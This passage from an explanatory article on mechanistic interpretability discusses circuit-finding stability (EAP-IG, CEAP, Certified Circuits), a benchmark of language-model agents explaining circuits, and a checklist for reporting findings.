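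Resampling the prompts 100 times needn't take 100 times as long with EAP-IG. The method averages scores over prompts, so a script can save each prompt's scores once and recompute only the averages. But if every prompt uses the same template, resampling can't show whether the result depends on that template. To check this, the researcher should use several templates and repeat the analysis with each one left out in turn.

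Some of the instability comes from EAP-IG itself, which multiplies an activation's total change by the average slope along the path between two prompts. The result can be wrong when most of the change happens where the slope is steep. Suppose an activation goes from 0 to 3 in the first half of the path, where the slope is 1, and from 3 to 4 in the second half, where the slope is 0. EAP-IG gives 4 × 0.5 = 2, although the output changes by 3. CEAP, which Wu and colleagues propose, multiplies each slope by the change at that step, which gives 1 × 3 + 0 × 1 = 3. Its circuits overlapped between samples about as much as EAP-IG's, and often more.

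### Certified Circuits

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) uses resampling to give a mathematical guarantee about which connections belong in a circuit. The procedure deletes each prompt with probability p, runs a search method on the rest, and repeats this 1,000 times. A connection enters the circuit if it appears in clearly more than a share c of the runs. If it is absent from more than that share, the procedure certifies that it doesn't belong. Otherwise, the procedure abstains and leaves the connection out.

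The guarantee works because an edited prompt can affect only the runs that keep it. If p is 0.95 and someone edits nine prompts, a run has a 0.95⁹ = 63% chance of deleting all nine. The edits can therefore change at most 37% of the votes. A connection with 90% of the votes keeps at least 53%, which is still a majority. With ten edits, it could fall just below half. In general, the number of edits that the guarantee covers is

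r = log(1.5 − c) / log p, rounded down

An edit here means adding, removing or replacing a prompt. The guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence. Anani and colleagues say that the certified circuit stays unchanged, which is slightly stronger than what their proof supports. For example, a connection that falls from 90% to 53% keeps its majority, but it would miss the 90% cut-off if someone reran the procedure on the edited prompts.

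The tests used GPT-2 Small, with EAP-IG as the search method. On the name task, the certified circuit reached 100% accuracy with 13% of the model's connections, compared with 30% for ordinary EAP-IG. On the year task, it needed 1% instead of 4%. On a harder name task with distracting text, it got 91% of prompts right, while an ordinary circuit of about the same size got 85%. These comparisons use the best settings for each task and test set, so they may slightly overstate the benefit.

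The number of prompts limits how strong the guarantee can be. Each task had 100 prompts for the search, so a run with p = 0.95 keeps five on average and covers eight or nine edits. The largest figures, 42 to 59 edits, use p = 0.99, which leaves an average of one prompt per run. If prompts were deleted independently, about 37% of those runs would have none left, so these figures deserve more caution. Anani and colleagues warn that high deletion rates can make the search worse on very small datasets.

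The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the search method picks the right connections. If the method makes the same mistake in nearly every run, the procedure certifies the mistake. The guarantee doesn't cover a complete change of wording either, since rewriting all 100 prompts counts as 100 edits.

### From a location to an explanation

A stable list of components still doesn't show what each one does. Working that out by hand is slow, so researchers have begun to give the job to language-model agents, which can write and run their own experiments. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, June 2026) presents a benchmark for this task.

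The benchmark has 84 small transformers that researchers trained to follow known programs, with 163 labelled components. One model computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x", so for "c, x, a" it returns 0, 1/2 and 1/3. A feed-forward block detects each "x", and an attention head in the next layer combines the results. The agent gets the circuit and some example inputs and outputs. It must give each component one of five role labels, describe what the component does, and work out the overall task.

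The researchers' agent, HyVE, works in a loop. It observes a component's activations, proposes a hypothesis, then designs and runs an intervention to test it. If the result refutes the hypothesis, the agent tries another, up to a limit of three. Khan and colleagues ran it with four language models:

| Model | Right role label | Quality of descriptions (0 to 1) | Right overall task | Code that ran without error |
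|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

The score for the role labels is less impressive than it looks, because 72 of the 163 components have the same label, and choosing that label every time would score 44%. The descriptions are a harder test. Two language models graded them, and the researchers kept the lower grade.

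The three stronger models nearly always proposed hypotheses that fitted their observations. Most problems arose when they tested these hypotheses. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but almost half of its code failed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote more reliable code, though its tests were weaker.

The tests matter because an agent can reach a correct explanation without testing it. On 31 of the circuits, Claude Code, a general coding agent, identified the overall task as often as HyVE did using the same Claude model. But Claude Code intervened on the model under study in only 15 cases. In 12 it only observed that model, and in the other four it guessed from the examples without loading it.

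Khan and colleagues also tried HyVE on ten components that Llama-3-8B uses, or appears to use, to add three numbers. Human judges rated eight of Claude's descriptions correct and two partly correct. GPT-5.4 got six right and three partly right. Gemini, which had the best descriptions on the benchmark, got only one right. Its errors often came from treating a suggestive logit-lens reading as evidence of a causal role. Agents are already useful for proposing explanations and designing tests, but a person should check that each test ran and could have refuted the explanation.

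### A checklist for findings

These items apply both to writing up a finding and to judging someone else's.

| What to report | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| The exact model, tool, version and loading options | A result from GPT-2 Small becomes a claim about language models in general |
| The number of prompts, their templates, and whether the sample excludes the model's mistakes | All the prompts share one template, or the model answers all of them correctly |
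| The metric, threshold, contrastive prompts and replacement values | A faithfulness score appears without the type of ablation |
| Separate prompts for finding the components and testing them | The same prompts serve both purposes |
| The effect of removing the components, the effect of keeping only them, and the same tests on matched random sets | Only one of these tests appears, or the random sets are much easier to beat |
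| How often each component reappears under resampling | There is one circuit and no measure of how much it varies |
| Results for each template or group of prompts | A single average covers everything |
| For each explanation, a prediction that could have failed and the result of the test, including failed code and unclear results | The explanation rests on top tokens or a few striking examples |
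| The range of prompts that the evidence covers, stated in the claim itself | The text refers to "the circuit" for a whole ability |
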